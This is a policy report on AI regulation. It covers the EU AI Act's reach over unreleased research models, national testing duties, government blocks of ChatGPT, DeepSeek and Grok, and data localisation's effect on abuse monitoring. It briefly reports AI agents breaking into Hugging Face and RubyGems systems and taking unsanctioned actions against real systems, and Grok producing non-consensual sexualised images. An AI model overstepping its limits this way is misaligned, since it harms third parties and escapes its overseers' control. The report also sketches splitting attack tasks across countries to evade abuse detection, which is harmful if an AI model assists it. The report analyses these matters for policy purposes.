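Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to these incidents. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) starts from this finding. The Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Both companies' incidents happened during testing. On the narrow reading, a host country can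 impose conditions on market access only once a company seeks it, so those conditions would not cover an unreleased model in a Californian data centre.

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. The Commission's guidelines partly support this view, since they treat a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An unreleased model that moderates a public chatbot would probably qualify. A research model that writes code for next year's product is a harder case, because including it would require a very broad reading of "essential".

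The Commission could also act through the models these companies already sell in Europe. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess risks that stem from its development, including poor isolation during testing. The guidelines treat everything that follows from one large pre-training run as part of a single model's life cycle, so if the research model came from the same run as a model on sale, the duties may cover it too. This seems close to the reasoning of the people who told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

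The research exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. This exception is a weak basis for a case over an agent that broke into a real company's servers. The agent did act in the real world, but the exception is meant for planned trials, and nobody planned the break-in.

The argument based on models already on sale looks the most promising for the Commission, because it does not require a court to treat an unreleased model as a product. But a company that trained a powerful model from scratch and kept it for its own research could still stay outside the rules until it released the model. Developers increasingly use AI to develop AI, as Andrš notes, so some of the most capable models may remain in this position for a long time. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

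### Duties outside the EU

Few other host countries could have this argument, because most impose no binding duty to test. Schwab and colleagues collected 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills from nineteen countries and the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They worked only from original texts and recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded an absence. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

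The search found 382 provisions, 85 of them (22%) in binding law. The EU has 26 of these 85 and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. The counts measure how much governments have written, so a long guidance document can add more provisions than a short, strict law. The categories are also based partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well. The study does not cover whether companies comply.

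Binding law is even scarcer on testing. Sixteen jurisdictions have 136 provisions on evaluation and verification between them, but only six are in binding law. Two of the six create institutions without requiring any testing. A third has the AI Office assess certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on the market, and a fourth, in Brazil, requires audits of AI used in courts. Schwab and colleagues count the other two, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act, as the only binding evaluation duties that apply to the model's developer.

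Yet according to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty on a developer. The abstract is wrong by the paper's own account, because the body treats Korea as an exception in several places.

The exception is weak, however, because Article 30 of the Korean law is mainly about government support for voluntary testing and certification. It requires businesses only to try to have AI for high-impact uses certified before they offer it. The researchers lacked fluent Korean and relied on AI-assisted translation, which may have made the duty look firmer than it is. A separate, stricter rule requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks. A developer can hardly do that without running tests, but the law leaves the choice of tests to the company. Only the EU, therefore, has a firm duty to evaluate the model itself.

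Other governments rely on cooperation, purchasing or published methods. Japan attaches testing requirements to its own purchases of generative AI, so they bind only companies that want to sell to the state. However, an expert interviewed for the research said that Japanese firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". This kind of pressure does not show up in a count of binding laws. Singapore and India publish detailed testing methods but do not require companies to use them. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have bills that would impose duties on providers, but none has passed.

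The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate, tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot make a company fix the problems it finds. It does have access to frontier models, however, and in July 2026 it reported that it had observed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The EU has far stronger legal powers, but at that point it did not yet have the right to demand documents.

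Supporters of host-country conditions can reply that the law matters because voluntary access lasts only as long as the company finds it convenient. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds. The British approach has so far produced better evidence, while the European approach gives a regulator more ways to use such evidence, so a host country would do best to combine the two.

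### Where the regulator takes the provider's word

Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 allow or require the company or agency to assess itself, and only 30 provide for an independent party. The EU's rules are stricter than most, but they also rely on the provider. The provider calculates how much computation it used and tells the Commission when it has crossed the threshold. It chooses many of the tests and reports the results. Under the Code, it also decides how much risk is acceptable.

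Incident reporting also depends partly on the company's own judgment. A company must report serious harm, but after a near miss, the Code lets it judge whether the event has undermined its case that the model is safe, so the people who can see the problem also decide whether to tell the regulator. In September, outside researchers published an account of an attack that OpenAI's agents had made in May on RubyGems, a library of shared software, but outsiders with the skill to trace such an attack will not always be looking for one.

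An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, makes the same complaint. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. Fines for misleading answers deter lying, but they do not address cases where a company has failed to notice a dangerous ability in its own model.

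The AI Office is adding other sources of information. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on the models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The companies probably agreed to give access, since the Commission said in December that it had not gone beyond requesting information. METR, an independent evaluator, has a contract to help the Office assess the risk that people lose control of a model.

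These are useful first steps, and the Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Independent evaluators who test frontier models under voluntary arrangements report that their access is uneven and that they get only days to work. Article 92 entitles the Commission to insist on better terms, but it will need enough skilled evaluators to use them.

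## Temporary blocks as a way to obtain safeguards

A government without skilled evaluators can still cut off a service until the company changes something. Italy did this to ChatGPT in 2023, Italy and South Korea acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and three South-East Asian countries blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026. In most cases the company made changes within weeks, mainly notices, forms and filters. Only the Korean regulator is known to have examined what the software did before letting the service return.

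### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) notes, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so any national privacy authority could act against it. On 30 March, Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI under the GDPR to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

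On 11 April, the Garante published its conditions. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use even if they had never opened ChatGPT, and offer a way to correct or delete false statements about them. It also had to ask Italian users their age. The Garante allowed more time for an information campaign in the Italian media and a working age-verification system.

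ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, and some of OpenAI's changes applied beyond Italy. The age check appeared only in Italy and was a button that a child could click. People across Europe could use the form for objecting to training. On 25 April, OpenAI had also given users worldwide a switch that kept their conversations out of training, but it did not tie this to the Italian order, so the order may not have prompted it. OpenAI said it could not yet correct what the model had learned about a person, and offered deletion instead. The Garante welcomed the changes based on a letter in which OpenAI described them.

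In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other breaches that the company had never launched the information campaign. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the other alleged breaches, including failing to report the March 2023 leak and lacking a legal basis for training. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

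The court considered only jurisdiction, the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with its main establishment in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the case at that point. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, and in June 2026 described the Italian case as closed "for now".

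The block therefore led to changes within four weeks, while the fine came nineteen months after the block and was later overturned. An Italian authority would find it harder to impose such a block again on a company established in Ireland. It could still take urgent measures, but the GDPR limits those to three months.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the app stores in January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they trained on it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. By then, the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores. On 30 January, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data, again under the GDPR, and opened an investigation. Many people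 in Italy could still open the website.

Italy got nothing further from DeepSeek under privacy law, but its competition authority got slightly more under consumer-protection law. In June 2025 the authority opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that the chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after the companies made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek had denied being subject to European law, but within a year it was negotiating with an Italian regulator. The case led only to clearer warnings, however, and the Garante's order remained in place.

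South Korea's privacy regulator sent DeepSeek its own questions on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. It suspended new downloads from 15 February on the regulator's recommendation, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

The regulator then analysed what the app was sending and found that DeepSeek had passed users' prompts to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, without telling users or asking their consent. DeepSeek stopped these transfers on 10 April. It also added an age check, a way for users to opt out of having their prompts used in training, and a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The product itself changed, and the regulator had the technical means to find the problem on its own. Outsiders can't easily tell whether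 DeepSeek also stopped the transfers in other countries.

DeepSeek may have cooperated with South Korea and rebuffed Italy because it had less to concede in Korea. Accepting the Garante's authority would have meant accepting that the GDPR applied to it, and with it the claims of every other European regulator, whereas in Korea it conceded only one country's law. Market size does not explain the difference, since the two countries have similar populations and the app was free in both.

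### Grok in South-East Asia

In late 2025, users of X found that Grok, which is built into the site, would undress people in photographs on request. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok made and spread on X at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample of Grok's images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that xAI began charging for making images with Grok on X on 9 January 2026, while the separate Grok app still made them for free.

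Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed within a day. Trajano's *Grok* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, gives 15 January as the date the Philippines announced its block, while NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok* (2026) gives 16 January. None of the three needed a new AI law, because they applied existing rules on illegal online content. They had all blocked pornography and gambling sites before. The Philippines treated Grok's undressing feature as a cybercrime. Malaysia had already warned X, and complained that X's safeguards relied on users to report images that had already been made. All three said they would restore access once the companies obeyed domestic law and prevented such images in advance.

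On 14 January, X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images. Some applied everywhere and others only in certain countries. The governments then obtained further promises.

| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Payment required to make images with Grok on X | Worldwide, but not in the separate app |
| No sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X | Worldwide |
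| No images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Only where such images are illegal; X named no countries |
| No image-manipulation features or pornographic content | Promised for the Philippines |
| "Additional preventive and security measures" | Promised to Malaysia |
| Written commitment to improve the service and prevent misuse | Given to Indonesia |

The Philippines said on 21 January that it would lift its block. *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (Lema, 2026) reports the country's cybercrime agency as saying that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation". The agency's fuller statement, quoted by NTD, describes a version modified specifically for the Philippines rather than a worldwide change. Malaysia restored access next, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that it could suspend Grok again if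 it found violations. The News International's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) attributes both decisions to commitments from X. In their statements, officials promised continued monitoring but mentioned no test of the new safeguards.

It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed to X's worldwide restrictions. The Philippine block came after X had announced them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on the day of the announcement. Pressure from its home country could have led X to impose the restrictions even without Indonesia's block. The local promises are much easier to attribute to the blocks, because X and xAI made them to the governments concerned to get the service restored.

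Two tests soon showed how limited the restrictions were. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people after 14 January, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a more detailed test by Reuters. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the person pictured had not consented, and sometimes added that the person was a victim of abuse.

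Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The drop could be due to chance in samples this small, and X did not answer questions about whether it had changed anything in between. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test does not cover the worst material. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time, which shows that the safeguard was technically feasible.

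The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the large number of images seen earlier. The worldwide change had therefore worked on the public account, but the private chatbot continued to produce such images. Reuters had no testers in Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, so its figures do not show whether Grok behaved better there.

### Action in Britain and the EU

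Neither Britain nor the EU blocked Grok. Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks from illegal content, as the Online Safety Act requires. It planned to test X and Grok in February and March 2026, using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). There is no record of an official test by the three governments that blocked Grok.

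Ofcom's investigation has already led X to close a gap that let some users see pornography without verifying their age. In October, Ofcom dropped that part of the case and moved to a decision on illegal content and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom has also warned that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. That restriction could apply to the separate Grok app.

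The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January and had not decided it by early December. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X's three reports never assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A finding against X on this point could oblige platforms to assess any chatbot they build in, which would be a broader safeguard than a promise about bikini images.

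The EU has also changed the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban covers systems sold or used in the EU, so a large provider could comply by applying a filter only to European users.

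Enforcement is still incomplete. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in the week before the ban began that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites still opened in Germany and Italy on the first day. The sites asked users to tick a box saying they had consent. When the publication tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph, none rejected it because of its content, and six displayed a nude version for free.

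### What made some blocks work better

Clear demands seem to have helped most. The Garante gave OpenAI a list of demands with deadlines, and OpenAI met most of them in under three weeks. DeepSeek had to address specific failings that the Korean regulator had found. The demands on Grok were broader, which left X and xAI to decide what an adequate safeguard was. However, a company given a precise list can do what is on it and little else. When the Garante asked for an age question, OpenAI added only a button for users to confirm their age.

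Safeguards that were easy to check helped less than one might expect, because someone still had to check them. Anyone with an account and a photograph of themselves can test whether Grok will undress them. A Philippine official could have repeated the Reuters test in an afternoon and made passing it the condition for lifting the block. The Korean regulator had the harder task of tracing data through an app, yet its case has the firmest evidence of a problem being found and dealt with.

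Market size is a weaker explanation. Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia, with more than 400 million people between them, obtained written promises, while Korea, with about 52 million, got DeepSeek to stop sending prompts to another company. Revenue might matter more than population for a company that depends on subscriptions or advertising, but there are too few cases here to show it.

The number of countries involved probably mattered for Grok. Two blocks and a British investigation within three days made the problem look international, and X restricted Grok's public posts everywhere. However, the three governments acted at the same time without coordinating. The Philippines agreed to lift its block while Indonesia's was still in force, and each accepted its own set of promises. Trajano argues for common standards across ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, because separate bans could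 leave people unprotected wherever safeguards are weakest. If the governments had jointly demanded that Grok refuse such requests from users anywhere, and had agreed on one test, xAI would have found it harder to satisfy them with a local version.

Such a demand would also have addressed the harm better, because someone in another country can upload a photograph of an Indonesian woman. Of the changes after 14 January, the worldwide restriction on public posts protected such women most.

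### VPNs, downloaded models and hidden abilities

People can get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of software developers in Italy with that of developers elsewhere in Europe on GitHub, a site for sharing code, during Italy's ChatGPT block. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools for bypassing censorship increased.

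A block can still give a government leverage even if some users get round it with a VPN. The company loses the users who don't bother with one, and business customers are unlikely to rely on a service they can reach only by evading the law. Brazil tried to keep up that pressure by setting a daily fine for using a VPN to reach X. But the people most determined to misuse a model are the most likely to get round a block, so it protects least against them while it lasts.

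Downloadable models weaken a block further, though this depends on its purpose. DeepSeek had published the parameters of its R1 model before Italy and Korea acted, so anyone could run a copy on their own computer. This arguably solved the privacy problem, since a local copy sends no prompts to China, but it made dangerous abilities harder to control, because a person running a copy can strip out the safeguards. Mantzarlis found at least two of the nudifier sites sending photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which Alibaba publishes for download. If the label is accurate, a regulator can act against the websites but gains little by threatening to block Alibaba's own chatbot.

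A more basic objection is that governments impose blocks over visible problems. Users noticed the leaked conversation titles and the photographs altered to undress people. A model's ability to help design a biological weapon might not show up in ordinary use, and the first clear sign of it could be an attack. A regulator needs test results or evaluators to find it earlier, and most countries that can order internet providers to block a website have neither.

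Supporters of blocks can answer that a visible failure is often a sign of wider neglect. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. A company with so few safety staff has probably not tested carefully for cyberattack or weapons risks either. A government that has blocked a service over images could therefore ask for the results of such tests before restoring access. The commitments the three governments announced in January and February dealt with sexual content and misuse in general terms, and officials mentioned no request for test results.

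## Data localisation and its effect on security

The Korean regulator objected to DeepSeek partly because the app was passing users' prompts to another company without telling them. Many governments try to prevent such problems by requiring companies to keep certain data inside the country. By 2021 at least 62 countries had imposed 144 such restrictions, roughly twice as many as in 2017, according to a count cited in *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025). Supporters hope that local authorities will be able to reach the data and foreign governments will not. Localisation raises a further concern for AI, because providers need their records of user activity to catch people who misuse a model.

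### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | What the company must do | Can the data also go abroad? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy | Keep a copy in the country | Yes | Russia's 2015 rule, as many companies applied it |
| Local storage only | Keep the only lasting copy in the country | Briefly, for processing | India's 2018 rule on payment data |
| Local processing | Run the computation in the country too, sometimes with local staff | Usually not | France's SecNumCloud certificate for cloud services, which accepts processing anywhere in the EU |
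| Transfer ban | Keep people abroad from receiving or viewing the data | No | Algeria's ban on transfers likely to harm public security |

A requirement to keep a local copy of data means the company needs some extra storage, but it doesn't change its security team's work. A ban on transferring data abroad directly affects that work, because an engineer in California who opens a log file held in Frankfurt has transferred the data, even though the file never left the server. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo study only transfer bans, which they call "hard" localisation. They also count rules that have the effect of a ban, such as European regulators' guidance after a 2020 court ruling on transfers to the United States. Trade agreements limit some of these rules.

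A government can also tighten a rule over time. Russia's law originally required companies to use databases in Russia when collecting Russians' personal data. It now forbids them to use databases outside Russia for this purpose, according to a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Lidings. Another law firm, Denuo, notes that companies often used a Russian database only as a step before sending the data abroad, and that this practice may have been illegal since 1 July 2025.

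### The arguments for localisation

One argument for data localisation is that it lets regulators get the records they need to check a company's conduct and protect the public. A company abroad may refuse to hand over its records, or a foreign court may forbid it to, but a local judge can seize records held in the country.

Regulators need records. India's central bank, for example, could hardly supervise payments without the "unfettered supervisory access" to payment data that it asked for. But storing data in a country does not guarantee that its regulators can read it. If a company encrypts its records and keeps the keys abroad, a judge who seizes the servers cannot read them. A law can instead require access wherever the company keeps the data, as the AI Act does for technical documentation. Companies with revenue in the host country have a reason to comply with such a law, and those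 without any could ignore a storage rule as easily as an access rule.

The argument also depends on the authorities using their access well. *Which Way for Data Localisation in Africa*, a brief from the African digital-policy organisation CIPESA, says it is plausible that African governments want local storage partly to make surveillance easier. Chatbot logs would be unusually useful for that purpose because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and politics.

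One argument for data localisation is that it protects citizens from foreign spying by keeping their data off the territory of foreign governments, which can compel companies to hand over data stored there. But a government can also order companies under its jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American company to produce data it controls, wherever it stores them. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

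Local storage helps most when the provider is also outside the foreign government's jurisdiction. SecNumCloud limits foreign ownership for this reason, so an American company can qualify only by letting a European-controlled firm run the service. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo accept that some countries want to reduce foreign surveillance, but consider a general ban on cross-border data transfers too broad. Much of the data that security teams exchange across borders, such as the addresses that attacks came from, has little to do with foreign intelligence.

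### Evidence on security

Governments often also promote localisation as protection against hackers. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo tested this idea against ISO 27002, an international standard listing the controls a well-run security department should have. They examined what would happen to each of the 14 controls in the 2013 edition if personal data could not leave a country. They used the EU's broad definition of personal data, which covers user names, device identifiers and the internet addresses in server logs. They also reviewed the earlier literature and about 200 comments on the European guidance, about a quarter of which raised concerns about localisation.

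They concluded that localisation would weaken 13 of the 14 controls. The exception was physical security, since a lock on a server room works the same under any data law. The most serious effects are on logging and the response to intrusions, because a central team could no longer monitor the whole system or follow an intruder from one country's network to another's. A company could avoid some of this by running its security from the one country that bans exports. But if a second country adopts the same rule, neither country's data can go to the other, and no team can monitor the whole system.

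The count of 13 does not measure how large the effects are. One reason the control on staff counts as weakened is that a manager abroad could not check which employees had finished their security training, and that gap is unlikely to let a hacker in. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo reasoned from the text of a standard and did not study actual breaches. Microsoft, which sells cloud services across borders, was among the funders.

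The companion paper *Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization, Organized by Techniques, Tactics, and Procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple model to estimate how much localisation delays the detection of an attack. An attacker works through a list of 100 million internet addresses at a rate of one a minute, and 100,000 of them belong to machines that carry a security company's sensor. When the attacker contacts one of these machines, the company recognises the attack and can protect the others. Each contact has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a sensor, so the chance of detection after *n* contacts is about 1 − 0.999^*n*. It reaches 80% after about 1,600 contacts, or 27 hours. If localisation splits the sensors into two equal groups that cannot share data, each group needs about 54 hours to reach 80% (the paper gives 55).

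The doubling follows from the assumption that each group has half the sensors. But the attacker still contacts machines in both groups, so at least one group will notice the attack within 27 hours in 80% of cases. The harm falls on the group that has not noticed it yet. If the law let the group that notices first warn the other, the second group would lose almost no time. Several of the paper's authors worked for CrowdStrike, which sells this kind of protection.

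American University's *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes* (2026) summarises a study by Akoto, Bradshaw and Herr, who assembled a global dataset of localisation laws and compared countries with and without them. They found that the laws had no discernible effect on the likelihood of breaches, and that countries with them were just as vulnerable to data theft and disruptive attacks as the others.

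This result undermines the claim that localisation keeps hackers out, but it does not confirm the prediction that localisation lets more in. Countries under heavier attack may be more likely to pass such laws, and many breaches never become public, so a comparison of countries could miss a modest effect in either direction. Rules on how companies protect data may prevent more breaches than rules on where they keep it. Researchers at the University of East Anglia found that data breaches became less likely at firms exposed to the GDPR.

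People who run corporate security report that data localisation harms it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Data Localization*, which draws on security chiefs including Mastercard's, lists weakened threat monitoring among the problems. The chiefs' evidence comes from experience, but they also have reason to dislike the rules because they have to implement them.

### LinkedIn in Russia

Russia's data localisation law took effect in September 2015. *Russia starts blocking LinkedIn website after court ruling* (Tsvetkova and Osborn, 2016) reports that LinkedIn, the American professional network, had more than 6 million registered users in Russia. The company did not store their data there, and a Moscow court ruled against it in August 2016. The law firm Hunton notes that the court also objected to LinkedIn's handling of data about people who had never signed up. Russia began blocking the site on 17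 November 2016.

LinkedIn met the regulator in Moscow that December, but Fortune (2017) reported in March that the talks had failed. The regulator said that LinkedIn's refusal to move its storage confirmed that the company was not interested in the Russian market. LinkedIn could probably have complied, since Elterman's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia* reports that Microsoft, which bought LinkedIn in 2016, had passed its own inspection that year. Complying may not have been worth the cost. The journalist Andrei Soldatov, quoted in DW's *LinkedIn vs. Russia*, called the company "relatively easy prey" because its Russian business was small.

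Facebook and Twitter did not comply either, and Russia fined them in 2019, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Russia did not block them until March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and it did so for other reasons. The block on LinkedIn lasted for years. *LinkedIn подала две заявки на регистрацию товарных знаков в России* (2026), by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reported in September 2026 that LinkedIn had applied to register two trademarks in Russia, though a company might do this only to protect its name. The block gave the regulator no better access to LinkedIn's records, and Russians lost the service.

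### Card payments in India

In April 2018, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave payment companies six months to store their full transaction data only in India. It later clarified that they could process a payment abroad if they deleted the data there within a day. Mastercard's head in India warned that removing Indian data from the company's global servers would weaken security over time. The warning is plausible partly because a thief may test a stolen card number in one country and use it in another, and that pattern is easier to detect with records from both countries.

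The Reserve Bank barred American Express from taking new customers in India from 1 May 2021, and Mastercard from 22 July, because they had not complied. Existing cards continued to work. The central bank lifted the bar on Mastercard in June 2022 and on American Express that August, once it was satisfied that each company complied.

The rule also burdened RBL Bank, whose credit cards all ran on Mastercard's network. The bank had to switch to Visa and expected the work to take eight to ten weeks. Mastercard had already announced in 2019 that it would invest another $1 billion in India over five years, partly in a local processing centre. More generally, ITIF (2021), which opposes localisation, used an economic model to estimate that a one-point rise in a country's index of data restrictions cuts its productivity by 2.9% over five years.

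In return, the Reserve Bank obtained complete records within its own jurisdiction and audits of how companies stored them. This improved supervision, but it is harder to tell whether it reduced fraud, because digital payments in India grew very quickly in the same years.

### TikTok in the United States and Europe

TikTok separated its American and European data mainly to persuade governments not to ban the app. In June 2022 it began sending all its American traffic to servers run by Oracle, an American cloud company. It also set up a subsidiary to control access to the data and assigned Oracle to inspect its source code. By 2024 TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on this. The US government still argued that it could not reliably check whether TikTok was complying, partly because the source code had about 2 billion lines.

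TikTok's storage of American users' data in the United States did not satisfy Congress, which passed a law in April 2024 requiring the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban. The data remain in Oracle's cloud, but since 22 January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance holds just under 20% has been responsible for them and for retraining the recommendation algorithm on them.

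ByteDance still owns TikTok's European business. In 2023, TikTok announced a European data security programme that it expected to cost €12 billion over ten years. It set up data centres in Ireland and Norway, and hired NCC Group, a British security company, to monitor the flow of data. In May 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator nevertheless fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected there.

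TikTok had also told the regulator that it had found some European data on servers in China, contrary to its earlier evidence. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July 2025. An Irish court let the transfers continue during TikTok's appeal against the first decision. TikTok said it found the data through monitoring it had set up under the European programme. If so, this is the clearest gain in oversight from the three cases, and it came from tracking where the data went and who opened them, since the new data centres alone would not have revealed the problem.

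### Data residency for AI models

AI companies now sell local storage to business customers under the name "data residency". OpenAI began offering it in Europe in February 2025, and in India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea that May. The customer chooses a region, and OpenAI stores the customer's prompts, the model's outputs and any uploaded files there. In some regions the model also runs locally, while in others only the storage is local. Running the model locally need not cost customers much more. In February 2026 Anthropic charged 10% extra for requests guaranteed to run only in the United States.

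Storing data locally does not change the model. The provider trains it wherever it has the computers, and the same parameters serve customers in every region. The contract and privacy law determine whether the provider may train on a customer's conversations, even if they are stored in the customer's country. Local storage can protect users' privacy, but it does not affect whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

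Local processing may even add a risk of theft, because the provider must copy the model's parameters to a data centre in the host country, and every extra copy is another target. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo point out that small markets may not be able to support even one world-class data centre. A country that requires local processing should therefore also set security standards for the data centre.

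Monitoring for abuse is the hardest part to localise. Providers use automated classifiers to score requests, have people review the worst ones, and search old logs for accounts that behave alike. In 2025, OpenAI let API customers store data outside the United States only if it had approved them for reduced abuse logging. For these customers, it either kept the content of requests out of its abuse logs or retained nothing at all. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, had staff in Europe review flagged requests from European deployments. This keeps the records available to reviewers, but they may still need to compare them with records from outside Europe.

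### How separated logs can hide a misuse campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, partly by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Suppose that a similar group wants to break into a water company, and that India, Brazil and Indonesia all forbid providers from sending chat logs abroad. The group opens four accounts in each country. It uses the Indian accounts to ask who works at the water company and how the company formats its email addresses. It uses the Brazilian accounts to ask about known flaws in the software that staff use to log in from home. It uses the Indonesian accounts to ask for a script to test the company's login page, claiming that the test is part of an authorised security check.

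Suppose also that the provider's investigators open a case when they see eight mildly suspicious requests about one organisation within a week. If twelve accounts each send one such request that week, a team with access to all the logs would investigate, but three local teams that see four requests each would not. The accounts may even share a payment card, but nobody is allowed to compare them. The provider could lower the local threshold to four, but its reviewers would then also investigate many ordinary contractors and students and have less time for each case.

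Separating data by country does more damage in the water company example than in the model of Swire and colleagues. In their model, a single contact with a sensor reveals the attack, so one country could warn the others. In the water company example, no country has anything to report, because only the combination is suspicious.

The numbers in this example are invented, and current residency offers are less restrictive than such a ban. These offers mostly cover business customers, and a classifier in any region can still block an openly malicious request. The problem would become serious if several large countries applied hard localisation to all chat logs.

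A host country could prevent most of this by allowing the provider to export a short record of each suspicious request. The record would contain the classifier's score and coded versions of the payment card number, the network address and the name of the target. If the provider codes a card number the same way in every country, the central team can see that twelve accounts used the same card without learning its number. The team could then open a case without reading anyone's conversations.

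To confirm the case, the team would have to read the twelve requests, which requires a second exception. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo propose a similar one for technical problems that local staff cannot solve, which would let experts abroad see the data if this is necessary and proportionate. For AI logs, the exception could cover only flagged accounts for a limited time and require the provider to record every access so the host's regulator can audit it. The host should also let the provider warn the water company and other AI providers, wherever they are.

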